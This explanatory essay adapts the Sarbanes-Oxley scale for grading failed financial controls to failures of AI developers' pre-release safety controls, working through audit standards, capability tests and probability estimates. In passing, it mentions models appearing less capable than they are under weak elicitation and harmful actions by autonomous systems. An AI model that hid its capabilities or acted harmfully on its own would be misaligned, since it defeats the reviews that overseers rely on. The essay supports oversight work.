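# Grading failures of AI safety controls on the Sarbanes-Oxley severity scale

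## Control failures and the AI release process

Auditors of US public companies grade failed financial controls by severity as deficiencies, significant deficiencies or material weaknesses. The scale dates from 2004 and grew out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. Companies that develop advanced AI models now run controls meant to keep a dangerous model from going into use before anyone has properly reviewed it. These controls also fail, but no regulator or standard-setter appears to have adopted a comparable scale for grading the failures. The accountants' scale is an obvious candidate, but whether it would work depends on how each of its parts translates when the feared outcome is a dangerous model going into use rather than an error in the accounts.

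### What a control is, and how it fails

A control is a step in a process meant to prevent a bad outcome or detect it in time. For example, a company might require a second person to approve every payment above $50,000, to stop theft and typing errors before the money leaves. At an AI developer, a similar control might require a safety committee to review the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and approve each new model before release.

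Both of these are preventive controls. A detective control works after the fact: someone compares the ledger with the bank statement each month, or scans users' conversations with a model for signs of misuse. The distinction comes from the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that auditors of US public companies follow when they examine financial controls. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees those auditors.)

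A control can fail because it is badly designed or because someone does not carry it out. In a design failure, the control is missing or would not achieve its purpose even if everyone followed it exactly. If the $50,000 rule applies to each invoice separately, a clerk can split a $90,000 payment in two without breaking the rule. Likewise, if the safety committee reviews only models with a new name, it will never see an update that makes an existing model far more capable.

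In a failure of operation, the rule is sound but people don't carry it out properly. For example, the second approver signs a stack of forms unread, or the committee votes before the test results arrive. The PCAOB also counts it as a failure of operation when the person performing the control lacks the authority or competence to do it well. This matters for AI because a committee could meet on schedule and read every page without understanding the test results, yet still look diligent in the minutes.

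The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Reminding staff to follow the procedure will not fix a badly designed control, which will keep letting problems through on every release until someone rewrites it. Auditors therefore test for the two separately, checking first whether the control would work if competent people performed it, and then whether it works in practice. The PCAOB ranks the ways of gathering this evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. For a capability test, the strongest evidence would come from running the test again.

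Under the same standard, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts still has to test the controls directly before concluding that they work. Likewise, a long run of harmless releases does not show that an AI developer's controls work, because the models might have been harmless even without a committee.

A *deviation*, which auditors also call an exception, is a single instance in which someone did not carry out a control as prescribed. It is not automatically a deficiency, which is a weakness in the control itself. Controls give reasonable assurance, not certainty, so in the PCAOB's view a control can have some deviations and still be effective. An auditor who finds one unsigned payment in a sample of sixty must then work out whether it was isolated or part of a pattern. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of capability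 evaluations three days past its own deadline. This is a clear example of a deviation. Whether it also reflected a deficiency depends on why the evaluations ran late and what the company did with its models in those three days.

### Why companies report on their financial controls

According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, a series of failures in financial reporting that began in 2001, Enron's and WorldCom's among them, ended in bankruptcies and corrected accounts that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 of the Act splits the work in two. Management assesses the company's controls over financial reporting every year and states its conclusion in the annual report. The outside auditor then examines the controls and gives an opinion of its own, and reports what it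 finds to the audit committee, the members of the board who oversee the accounts. (Congress later excused companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and some young companies, from the auditor's half.)

The grades are used to decide who must be told about a deficiency. The auditor reports an ordinary deficiency to management in writing and tells the audit committee that it has done so. It must report a significant deficiency to the audit committee in writing. For a material weakness, the auditor must write to both and issue an adverse opinion, which tells shareholders that the company's controls are not effective. One material weakness is enough to require an adverse opinion, however well the other controls work. The grade depends roughly on how likely an error is to get through and how large it could be.

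### From training to release

Auditors often learn a process by following one transaction from its origin to the final accounts and asking at each step what could go wrong. The PCAOB calls this a walkthrough, and the method also works for an AI model.

A developer's safety framework outlines its release process. It is a published policy on which capabilities the developer tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides on release. Anthropic published the first one and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares all twelve. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write such a framework, publish it and comply with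 it. The frameworks all differ, so the process described below is a composite.

**Training.** Controls begin before the model is finished. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who has them can use to run the model. Eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability level, regardless of release plans.

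**Capability tests.** Developers test the model against thresholds they set in advance. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. The reliability of these tests depends on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to draw out everything the model can do. If elicitation is weak, a model can appear less capable than it is and pass when it should fail. Seven of the twelve frameworks address elicitation.

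**Safeguards.** If the model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add protections, such as limits on who gets access or classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content). All twelve frameworks include such protections, and nine include conditions for holding a model back when the protections are not ready.

**Risk write-up and decision.** The developer then compiles the evidence and decides whether to go ahead. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, in-house experts draft a risk report, and separate internal reviewers look for gaps in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Afterwards they send the report, the reviewers' comments and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board. The board must approve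 the report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway.

An auditor would also notice the timing. Under version 3.0 these reports appear every three to six months and not with each release, so a new model can go out between two of them. The policy covers that gap with a lighter requirement: when the company releases a model that it judges significantly more capable, it must publish a discussion of what the model changes in the last report's analysis. (Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.)

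**Deployment.** The control at this stage is that the deployed model should be the same one that was tested. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors compare the two files cryptographically. Any further training after the tests would break the match.

**Monitoring.** Once the model is released, the controls become detective. Staff and automated systems monitor the logs for misuse, investigate incidents, and tighten the safeguards after a failure.

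Each of these controls can fail in design or in operation. The failures in the table are hypothetical, but they are all of ordinary kinds.

| Stage | Control | Failure of design | Failure of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests at set intervals | No rule for what happens after an alarming result | Staff skip an interval |
| Capability tests | Comparison with thresholds | The test is too crude to show what the model can do | Testers leave out a technique that the protocol requires |
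| Safeguards | Protections that match the test result | The classifier screens only English | An engineer turns the classifier off for one customer and forgets |
| Risk write-up | Separate reviewers | The reviewers work for the head of the product launch | The reviewers get the draft an hour before the deadline |
| Decision | Approval by named officers | The rule covers new models but not updates | The launch goes ahead before the approval |
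| Deployment | Released version matches tested version | Nobody has the job of checking | Someone sees the mismatch and waves it through |
| Monitoring | Logs and investigation | The logs expire before investigators need them | Alerts pile up unread |

### The outcome to prevent

In financial reporting, the bad outcome is a material misstatement, meaning accounts wrong by enough to matter to investors. The counterpart in the AI release process is an *unreviewed dangerous release*, which happens when a company releases a model with dangerous capabilities or propensities, internally or externally, and the required safety review was skipped, incomplete or wrong.

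A release must meet both halves of the definition to count as an unreviewed dangerous release. If a developer skips the review and the model turns out to be harmless, a control has failed and an auditor should record it, but the release doesn't count. A release also doesn't count if tests show that the model could help a novice build a weapon, and the company releases it behind safeguards that a sound review found adequate. The difficult case is a review in which everyone did their part and completed the paperwork but reached a false conclusion, perhaps because the tests missed what the model could do. That release counts, though the company may not know it on the day of release.

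The definition includes "inside the company" because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Gomez and colleagues list misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by the system when it works autonomously. Developers have started to place controls at this earlier stage. Anthropic's version 3.0 brought some internal models into its risk reports, including at least those it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on the review before internal deployment. Outsiders see little of this stage, and in December 2025, when Gomez and colleagues wrote, external checks largely could not reach it.

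### An auditor finds a failure

That leaves the company's own auditors, if it has any. Schuett (2024) argued for having them in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. An internal audit team is separate from senior management, checks whether the company's risk management works, and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. It is the third of three lines in the standard corporate scheme. The first line builds the product and owns the risk, the second advises and challenges the first, and internal audit checks both.

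Schuett expects an internal audit team to catch ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers somewhere to go. The supporting evidence comes from studies of other kinds of organisation, which associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That association could also arise because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practices.

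Gomez and colleagues extended the idea by specifying what the team would examine, how often, and with what access to secrets. They want auditors to look at the models and technical systems as well as the governance around them, because a company can have good governance on paper while its technical systems fail. Their example is Equifax, the US credit bureau. In 2017 it had risk registers and written incident policies, but attackers got in through known vulnerabilities it had not patched.

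Their paper also includes a sample audit finding, rated "Medium". Investigators of an incident find that the logs hold too little of the conversation to reconstruct what happened, because routine deletion has already purged the key data. The recommended fix is to keep flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days.

The paper gives no rule for arriving at that rating, since the finding is only an illustration and grading is not the paper's subject. Its sample risk register scores the dangers a company faces, such as a 10 for the risk that an evaluation misses a material capability and a 15 for the theft of model weights by a state, but it doesn't score failed controls. One auditor could defend "Low" for the missing logs because nothing dangerous got out as a result, while another who agreed on every fact could defend "High" because without logs nobody can tell whether the other controls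 held. How serious is it, then, when an internal auditor finds that one of the steps between training and monitoring has failed?

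## How the Sarbanes-Oxley scale grades a failed control

For financial controls, the PCAOB answers that question in nine paragraphs of AS 2201, numbered 62 to 70. An example makes them easier to follow. Suppose that a company requires a second person to approve every payment above $50,000, and that these payments add up to $200 million a year. An auditor tests 25 of them and finds one that went out without the second approval. The payment was correct, and nobody stole anything. At this company, an error of $20 million in the accounts would be large enough to matter to investors. (Auditors call that figure *materiality* and settle on it when they plan the audit.)

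### The three grades

The lowest grade is a *deficiency*, which applies when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements on time in the normal course of their work. The highest is a *material weakness*, which is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement of its annual or interim accounts on time. The middle grade, a *significant deficiency*, is less severe than a material weakness but "important enough to merit attention" from the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.

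Of the two upper grades, only the material weakness has a test of likelihood and size in its definition. The auditor identifies a significant deficiency by judgment, as the Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) points out, and the judgment is mostly about who should be told about the problem. Most of the procedure in AS 2201 therefore serves to decide whether something is a material weakness. That emphasis goes back to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires auditors to describe, at a minimum, the material weaknesses they find. The background to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the 2004 predecessor of AS 2201, quotes this requirement.

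The PCAOB took the meaning of "reasonable possibility" from an older accounting rule on uncertain future losses, which sorts events into "probable", "reasonably possible" and "remote". An event in either of the first two groups meets the threshold. A remote event has only a slight chance of happening, so a misstatement can be fairly unlikely and still be reasonably possible.

### Judging what could have happened

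The auditor first collects every deficiency that has come to light, including those reported by the company's internal auditors, and must evaluate the severity of each one. Auditors don't have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, so the PCAOB tells them not to issue a report stating that they found no lesser deficiencies.

Management assesses its controls as of a single date, usually the end of the financial year. A company with a material weakness in March can still receive a clean opinion for December if it installs a better control early enough for the auditor to test it. BDO's *Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies*, an accounting firm's guide for managers, recommends the stricter practice of grading every deficiency found during the year, repaired or not. An AI developer would need the stricter practice, because repairing the review process in December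 does nothing about a model released without review in March.

Severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be. It does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. In the payments example, the one unapproved payment was correct, but that does not lower the grade, because the auditor has to consider what other payments could have gone out without approval.

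*The New Importance of Materiality* (Vorhies, 2005) gives the example of a trader who fails to record a trade, and nobody notices for several reporting periods. The misstatement is the size of that trade, but the deficiency is larger because it covers all the trades that could have gone unrecorded before some other control exposed the problem. Similarly, if an employee gets around a control and steals some money, the auditor grades the control on how much the employee could have taken.

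Companies have an incentive to assess only the error they found, since it is usually smaller than the errors the deficiency could have caused. Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* describes a warning about this from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies. At a 2018 accounting conference, the staff said they may object to a company's conclusion if its analysis did not fully evaluate all the misstatements that could have resulted from the deficiency. The same rule applied to AI would prevent a developer from arguing that a skipped review was minor because the model turned out to be harmless.

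To judge the likelihood, the auditor considers a list of risk factors:

- the nature of the accounts involved (dealings with the company's own directors or their relatives, for example, carry more risk than routine sales)
- how easily someone could lose or steal the asset
- how much judgment it takes to work out the correct amount
- whether other controls depend on the failed one or duplicate it
- how the deficiencies interact with each other
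- what the deficiency could lead to in future

The PCAOB lets an auditor conclude from these factors that a misstatement is reasonably possible without stating a percentage or range. In the payments example, cash is easy to steal, which raises the risk, but the correct amount of a payment is usually printed on an invoice, which lowers it.

To judge the magnitude of the possible error, the auditor looks at how much money passes through the failed control in the current period and in future periods. BDO gives the example of a company that reviews only sales invoices above $50,000. The unreviewed invoices total $10 million, so the auditor starts with $10 million as the possible error, however well the company reviews the larger invoices.

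An account can generally be overstated by no more than the amount recorded in it. If the books show $5 million owed by customers, at most $5 million is fictitious. Understatement has no such limit, because an unrecorded debt could be any size. A failed AI safety control seems closer to understatement, because the developer's records show the dangers that its tests found but put no upper limit on the dangers they missed.

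The PCAOB also notes that a small misstatement is often more probable than a large one. The auditor therefore can't judge likelihood and magnitude separately and then combine the answers. A company that makes thousands of payments a year will almost certainly get some wrong, and the errors could conceivably total $20 million, but that doesn't make a $20 million error reasonably possible. By definition, a material weakness requires a reasonable possibility of a material error.

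The auditor then adjusts the grade for any compensating control precise enough to catch a material error, and considers whether deficiencies that affect the same part of the accounts together amount to a material weakness. The Institute of Internal Auditors adds that if a company identified a control as necessary to stop material errors, and that control fails, the assessor should presume a material weakness until someone shows otherwise. Without that presumption, whoever wants the lower grade would tend to get the benefit of the doubt.

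### Four indicators of a material weakness

Paragraph 69 of AS 2201 lists four findings as indicators of a material weakness, each of which suggests that the problem extends beyond one control. The paragraph doesn't explain why it includes them, but the reasons are not hard to infer.

The first is fraud by senior management, whether or not the amount is material. If a finance director files a false expense claim for a trivial sum, such as $5,000, the auditor has reason to doubt every control that relies on that person's honesty, because senior managers supervise the controls and can override them.

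A company may also have to restate published accounts to correct a material misstatement. By then the error has passed through the controls on individual transactions, the end-of-period checks, and management's review, so at least one control failed or was missing at each stage.

A material misstatement in the current accounts also counts against the company if the auditor discovers it and the company's own controls would not have detected it. The company can fix the error before publishing the accounts, but it cannot take credit for the discovery because the auditor's work is not part of its controls. By the same logic, if an outside tester found a dangerous capability that an AI developer's own tests would have missed, the discovery would count against the developer's controls, even if it came in time to stop the release.

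The last indicator is ineffective oversight by the audit committee. This committee receives the auditor's reports on significant deficiencies and is supposed to make sure management acts on them. If it doesn't, problems can go unfixed for years even though the auditor reports every one. An auditor who concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective must tell the whole board of directors in writing.

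An indicator is strong evidence, but it does not settle the grade. Under the 2004 standard, a material misstatement that the company's controls had missed automatically counted as at least a significant deficiency, but AS 2201 sets no such minimum.

### The "prudent officials" test

Under paragraph 70, the auditor considers how much detail and assurance would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" that the company records its transactions properly. If the deficiency might prevent such officials from being satisfied, the auditor should treat it as another indicator of a material weakness.

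In the payments example, the auditor would ask whether a careful person would be comfortable with about one in 25 large payments leaving their own account without the second approval they had required. Many people would not be, even if no money had gone missing so far.

The test can raise a grade when a prudent official would be worried, but the standard has no rule for lowering a grade when the official would not be. The test is meant to catch cases where each step of the analysis looked reasonable but the result does not. The PCAOB made it stricter when it rewrote the standard. Under the 2004 version, a deficiency that *would* prevent prudent officials from reaching that conclusion counted as at least a significant deficiency. Now a deficiency that only *might* prevent it is an indicator of the highest grade.

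The test's weak point is that the official is imaginary, so two auditors who disagree about a deficiency will probably imagine officials who disagree about it too. Even so, the test means that the company needs more than just an argument for the lower grade. It needs one that a careful person with something at stake would accept.

### What each grade sets off

The table sets the auditor's duties under AS 2201 beside the duties of management, as BDO describes them, and adds what shareholders learn.

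| Grade | What the auditor does | What management does | What shareholders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Writes to management and tells the audit committee that it has done so | Discusses it with the auditor | Usually nothing |
| Significant deficiency | Also writes to the audit committee about the deficiency itself | Reports it to the audit committee and the auditor | Usually nothing |
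| Material weakness | Writes to management and the audit committee, and issues an adverse opinion | Discloses it in the annual report | That the controls are not effective, and which weakness is responsible |

The biggest step is from significant deficiency to material weakness, because that is when the problem becomes public. With a single material weakness, neither management nor the auditor may call the controls effective, even if they note the weakness as an exception. If management's report omits a material weakness, the auditor's report must disclose the omission and describe the weakness.

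Auditors can give an adverse opinion on a company's controls and still find that its accounts are correct, because they also check the figures directly. They must disclose whether the adverse opinion affected their opinion on the accounts.

The grade also affects what counts as a repair. BDO warns managers that a deficiency does not go away just because time passes without another error. The company has to fix the cause, and the new control has to work for long enough to show the problem is gone.

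### Why the PCAOB changed the wording in 2007

The first version of the scale, in the 2004 standard usually known as AS 2, defined its grades differently. A significant deficiency left "more than a remote likelihood" of a misstatement that was "more than inconsequential". A material weakness was a significant deficiency, or a combination of them, that left more than a remote likelihood of a material misstatement.

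Companies and auditors spent more on this work than expected. In 2007, the PCAOB replaced AS 2 with *Auditing Standard No. 5*, now numbered AS 2201. In the accompanying release, the board concluded that audits of controls had brought real benefits, but that they at times seemed to take more effort than an effective audit required. It attributed part of the excess to the definitions. Compliance Week reprinted the board's reasoning from the December 2006 proposal.

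"More than remote" and "reasonable possibility" mean the same thing, since both cover everything that is either reasonably possible or probable. But the board found that some auditors and companies had taken "more than remote" to mean something much less likely than a reasonable possibility, and so were treating far-fetched errors as potential material weaknesses. The board replaced the phrase to correct this misreading, without changing the threshold.

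The old definition of a material weakness was written in terms of significant deficiencies, so auditors worried that they had to find all the significant deficiencies to be sure of finding the material weaknesses. The new definition refers simply to deficiencies. Critics also complained that the phrase "more than inconsequential" led companies to spend their time finding, discussing and fixing things that hardly mattered.

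The board first proposed to define a significant deficiency as one that left a reasonable possibility of a "significant" misstatement, meaning a misstatement that was less than material but still deserved attention. Some commenters found this too subjective, and at least one wanted to abolish the grade. The board kept the grade but removed the likelihood test. It also moved the rules about significant deficiencies to the section on communication, so that no one would think they had to search for them.

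Some doubted that new words would help. Mike Tankersley, a securities lawyer, told Compliance Week that the proposal looked "a bit like rearrangement of the deck chairs", because auditors would still fear being sued if they did less. Tom Selling, a financial reporting consultant, wanted the PCAOB to give a number because, he said, every auditor would argue about what a remote likelihood is, "whereas no one can argue what 0 ...".

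Selling was right that the words could confuse people, as the misreading of "more than remote" had just shown. A number would have fixed the threshold, but auditors would still have had to estimate whether the chance of a material error in a particular company was 0.3 or 0.5, and much of the disagreement about a grade is over that estimate. A numerical threshold is more useful when people have data to estimate the probability with. Auditors of routine payments often have such data, but it may not exist for a failed AI safety control.

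### Adding arithmetic to the judgment

Before the PCAOB revised its standard, the accounting profession tried to use arithmetic to make the grades more consistent. In October 2004, nine accounting firms, including Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, published *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* with William Messier, an accounting professor at Georgia State University.

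The firms had reached a third version by December 2004, which was to be the last, according to *Auditors Issue Joint Framework for Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies* (2005), a news item from the following month. This version kept the method for individual transactions and added guidance on controls that affect the whole company and on how to combine deficiencies. Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB formally adopted the framework, and the AS 2 definitions it relies on no longer apply. It is still useful as a worked method for turning a test result into a grade.

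The method starts with *gross exposure*, a worst-case estimate of the amount that passed through the failed control. In the payments example, this is $200 million. The auditor tested 25 payments and found one deviation, a rate of 4%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could easily be higher. The firms therefore used an *upper limit deviation rate*, a statistical estimate that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. Here it is about 14.7% at 90% confidence.

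Multiplying the two gives the *adjusted exposure*:

$$\$200\text{ million} \times 14.7\% \approx \$29\text{ million}$$

The auditor then compares this figure with two thresholds. The first is 20% of materiality, here $4 million, at or above which the firms presumed an error to be more than inconsequential. The possible error of $29 million is well above that, so the failure is at least a significant deficiency unless another control does the same job or would catch the error. The second threshold is materiality itself, $20 million. The possible error exceeds this too, so the grade is a material weakness unless a compensating control would catch a material error, or a closer look at the risk factors shows that the chance of one is remote. If the grade is lower than a material weakness, the prudent officials test can still raise it.

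The choice of deviation rate has a large effect on the result:

| Deviation rate used | Rate | Share of $200 million | Compared with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate found in the sample (1 in 25) | 4% | $8 million | Below |
| Upper limit for 1 in 25 | 14.7% | $29 million | Above |
| Upper limit after 13 more payments without a deviation (1 in 38) | 9.85% | $19.7 million | Just below |
| No control at all | 100% | $200 million | Far above |

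The failure would be a significant deficiency at the rate found in the sample, but it is a potential material weakness at the upper limit. The $21 million difference comes from the auditor's uncertainty after testing only 25 payments, not from anything the company did. The framework counts that uncertainty against the company, which seems right, since a company could otherwise improve its grades by arranging for less testing.

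The third row shows the reverse effect. Auditors could extend the test if they had reason to think the deviation was not representative. If they tested thirteen more payments and found them all approved, the adjusted exposure would fall just under materiality and the upper limit would fall below 10%. The firms expected roughly that limit from a test that gives high assurance, so the auditor might even dismiss the deviation as negligible. The extra testing could therefore turn a potential material weakness into no deficiency, although nothing at the company had changed.

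The result could also be too high or too low. The calculation counts the full amount of every payment without a second approval as an error, though most such payments are probably fine. It also assumes that the deviations are spread evenly across the money. If approvers tend to skip the largest payments, or if a thief chooses which payments to push through, 14.7% of the payments could account for much more than 14.7% of the value.

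The nine firms wrote that they had not tried to build a purely quantitative model, that applying the framework mechanically would not necessarily lead to the right answer, and that different people could reach different conclusions from similar facts. The framework's main benefit may be that it makes disagreements easier to locate, since two auditors who reach different grades can check whether they differ over the amount exposed, the deviation rate, or the other controls.

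The firms presumed that a single exception in a control that operates less often than daily was a deficiency, unless further testing showed otherwise. This rule would cover most controls on releasing an AI model, because a committee that approves a few models a year makes too few decisions for a sample of 25.

### Controls that act through other controls

The October 2004 framework did not cover general controls over computer systems, such as the rule that someone must review every program change before it goes into use. These controls are harder to grade because their failure affects the accounts only indirectly, by weakening another control that may then let a wrong number through.

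The Institute of Internal Auditors proposed tracing the effects of a failed control one step at a time. Suppose a company's payment software blocks any large payment without a second approval, and an auditor finds that programmers have been changing the software without review. The assessor first asks whether the missing reviews mean the company can no longer rely on its program changes being authorised and tested. If so, the assessor asks whether there is a reasonable possibility that a bad change has disabled the block on payments. The last question is whether, with the block disabled, there is a reasonable possibility that a material error would get past all the other controls. The failure is a material weakness only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

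The missing logs in Gomez and colleagues' sample finding are a failure of this type. Deleting a log prevents investigators from learning whether a safeguard failed, but does not itself release a dangerous model. The grade should therefore depend on which safeguards the company monitors through those logs and how much harm those safeguards prevent.

Assessing each link separately can exaggerate the risk, however. If three links each have a 30% chance of failing once any earlier links have failed, each failure is a reasonable possibility, but the chance that all three fail is less than 3%, which many auditors would probably call remote. An assessor who checks the links one by one still has to estimate the chance that they all fail.

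## How likely a failed control is to let a dangerous model out

Grading a failed control on AI releases involves the same kind of multiplication. Before an unreviewed dangerous release can happen, the model has to be dangerous, the control has to fail on that model, and every other control has to miss the problem:

$$P(\text{unreviewed dangerous release}) = P(D) \times P(F \mid D) \times P(M \mid D, F)$$

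*D* means that the model is dangerous, *F* that the control fails, and *M* that all the other controls miss the danger. The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that the control fails when the model is dangerous.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the next model is dangerous, a 20% chance that the safety committee would fail to review such a model properly, and a 50% chance that the compensating controls would then miss it too. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 1% chance that a dangerous model gets out. Splitting up the estimate lets two assessors see where they disagree. The first factor depends on the model, the second on the control that failed, and the third on the compensating controls.

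An auditor of payments can mostly ignore the first factor. The nine accounting firms calculate adjusted exposure as if every unapproved payment were wrong, which is crude but tolerable. But treating every unreviewed AI model as dangerous would give a skipped review of a small translation model the same grade as a skipped review of the world's most capable model.

### The same lapse a year later

The chance that a model is dangerous generally rises with its capability. A model that knows little biology can't help a novice create a biological threat, whether or not anyone tests it. Its successors may come close to having that ability and then gain it.

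Suppose a developer skips one review this year, when the chance that the model is dangerous is 2%, and another next year, when it is 20%. If the other two factors stay at 20% and 50%, the likelihood of releasing a dangerous model rises from 0.2% to 2%. The second lapse could therefore deserve a higher severity grade, even though the staff made the same mistake.

The rise isn't automatic, because a developer may follow its strongest model with a smaller, cheaper one, and better training may make a capable model less likely to cause harm. But an assessor still has to reassess the grade each year.

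The accounting standard partly allows for this. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether changes in the volume or nature of transactions have made a control riskier. It also lets them test less in later years if earlier audits support a lower assessment of risk. An AI auditor who tested less for that reason could do the least testing when the models were most dangerous.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI developers and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. Grades could work the same way. An assessor might grade a skipped review as a deficiency on the assumption that no current model is close to the biological threshold, then reopen the grade when a model gets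 close.

Aviation has a stricter approach. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, says that manufacturers should usually assume a probability of 1 for meeting a condition the airplane is designed for, such as flying in cloud. The equivalent for AI would be to judge a release review as if a dangerous model had just arrived, because that is what the review is for. The assessor would then not have to estimate how likely a dangerous model is to arrive, which is the hardest estimate in the chain. The drawback is that lapses on harmless models get higher severity grades than they deserve, so the assumption makes most sense for a developer's strongest models.

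### When the strongest models get the shortest reviews

An assessor can have the right average for each factor and still get the wrong answer by multiplying them. Suppose a developer releases ten models, two of them dangerous, and cuts short two of the ten reviews. Multiplying 20% by 20% gives a 4% chance that a given release is both dangerous and badly reviewed. But if the shortened reviews were of the two dangerous models, the true figure is 20%.

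We might expect such a link because the strongest model is usually the one the company most wants to launch before a rival does. It also needs the most testing, so a fixed launch date cuts the most from its review. The link could run the other way if the company reviews its flagship most carefully and approves minor updates with little scrutiny.

A company's records can show which tendency is stronger. An auditor could list the releases in order of capability and compare how long the testers had, which tests they dropped, and how many hours passed between the final report and the decision. With only a few releases, the pattern may be unclear, but the auditor still shouldn't assume that the factors are independent.

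The FAA tells manufacturers to check that a system failure and the conditions around it are independent before combining their probabilities, or to account for the link between them. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer has to meet the limit for that phase and can't average the risk over the whole trip. Similarly, a developer that reviews nine minor updates perfectly but rushes the review of its flagship model shouldn't get credit for a 90% success rate.

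### What a dozen clean reviews can prove

A company's record of past reviews gives some evidence about how often its control fails, but less than one might expect. Suppose that a safety committee has reviewed 12 releases and an auditor finds nothing wrong with any of the reviews. If each review has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, then the chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

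$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 12 reviews, the limit is about 22%. A committee that fails on more than one release in five could still produce a record this good about once in twenty times. If the company skipped one of the 12 reviews, the limit rises to about 34%. (That figure comes from the chance of seeing at most one failure.)

| Reviews checked | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
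|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

An auditor can check as many cases as needed at a company that pays thousands of invoices a year, but an AI developer may have only a handful of major releases. The nine firms' *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* sets a looser benchmark for frequently performed manual controls, requiring 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10%. Even that takes 22 reviews without a failure. At six releases a year, a developer would need almost four years, and by then it would probably have changed both its models and its procedure.

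The auditor may have other reasons to think the rate is below the upper limit, which is not a best guess. When a control operates rarely, much of the evidence must come from examining each case closely. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. A single skipped review can therefore be strong evidence that a control is not working, especially if the auditor learns that a manager ordered it.

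An auditor who checks all 12 of a developer's releases knows exactly how many reviews took place, so there is no sampling error about the past. A complete check like this would be enough to establish whether last year's payments were correct. But the board also needs to know how likely the control is to fail for the thirteenth model. The 12 results give only an estimate of that, because they came from a process that could have gone differently if a reviewer had fallen ill or a rival had launched a week earlier.

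Repairs shorten the usable record further. If the company rewrites its procedure after a skipped review, most of its past reviews followed a procedure it no longer uses. After one clean review under the new procedure, the upper limit is 95%.

The second factor in the chain is the chance that the control fails *on a dangerous model*. If only two of the 12 models were dangerous, the committee has faced two real tests, and passing both puts an upper limit of 78% on that chance. A developer could test the committee more often by slipping in cases such as disguised results from a model it knows to be dangerous, and seeing whether the reviewers object. Dozens of these trials would be a much better test of whether the committee can read the evidence than a year of ordinary releases, but they wouldn't show whether the capability tests produce the right evidence.

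### What accountants mean by "remote"

An assessor who has estimated the likelihood then decides whether it amounts to a reasonable possibility. The PCAOB sets no percentage for that term, but researchers have asked accountants many times what number they would put on it.

Harrison and Tomassini (1989), in *Judging the probability of a contingent loss*, asked 45 experienced auditors at the eight largest accounting firms to place the boundaries between "remote," "reasonably possible" and "probable." On average, they put the lower boundary at 16% and the upper one at 68%. The auditors agreed more closely about the lower boundary, the one that matters for a material weakness.

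In *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, Shying gave 55 auditors in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore a list of phrases without context and asked for the minimum probability each one conveys. The standard deviations in the table show how widely the answers varied.

| Auditors in Shying's survey | "Remote": average (standard deviation) | "Reasonably possible": average (standard deviation) |
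|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 9% (7 points) | 58% (17 points) |
| Malaysia | 9% (13 points) | 55% (27 points) |
| Singapore | 12% (10 points) | 65% (12 points) |

The Malaysian auditors' answers had a standard deviation of 27 points, so one auditor could easily have answered 30% and another 80%. In Singapore, the average for "reasonably possible" was slightly higher than the average for "probable", although the accounting rule ranks "probable" as more likely.

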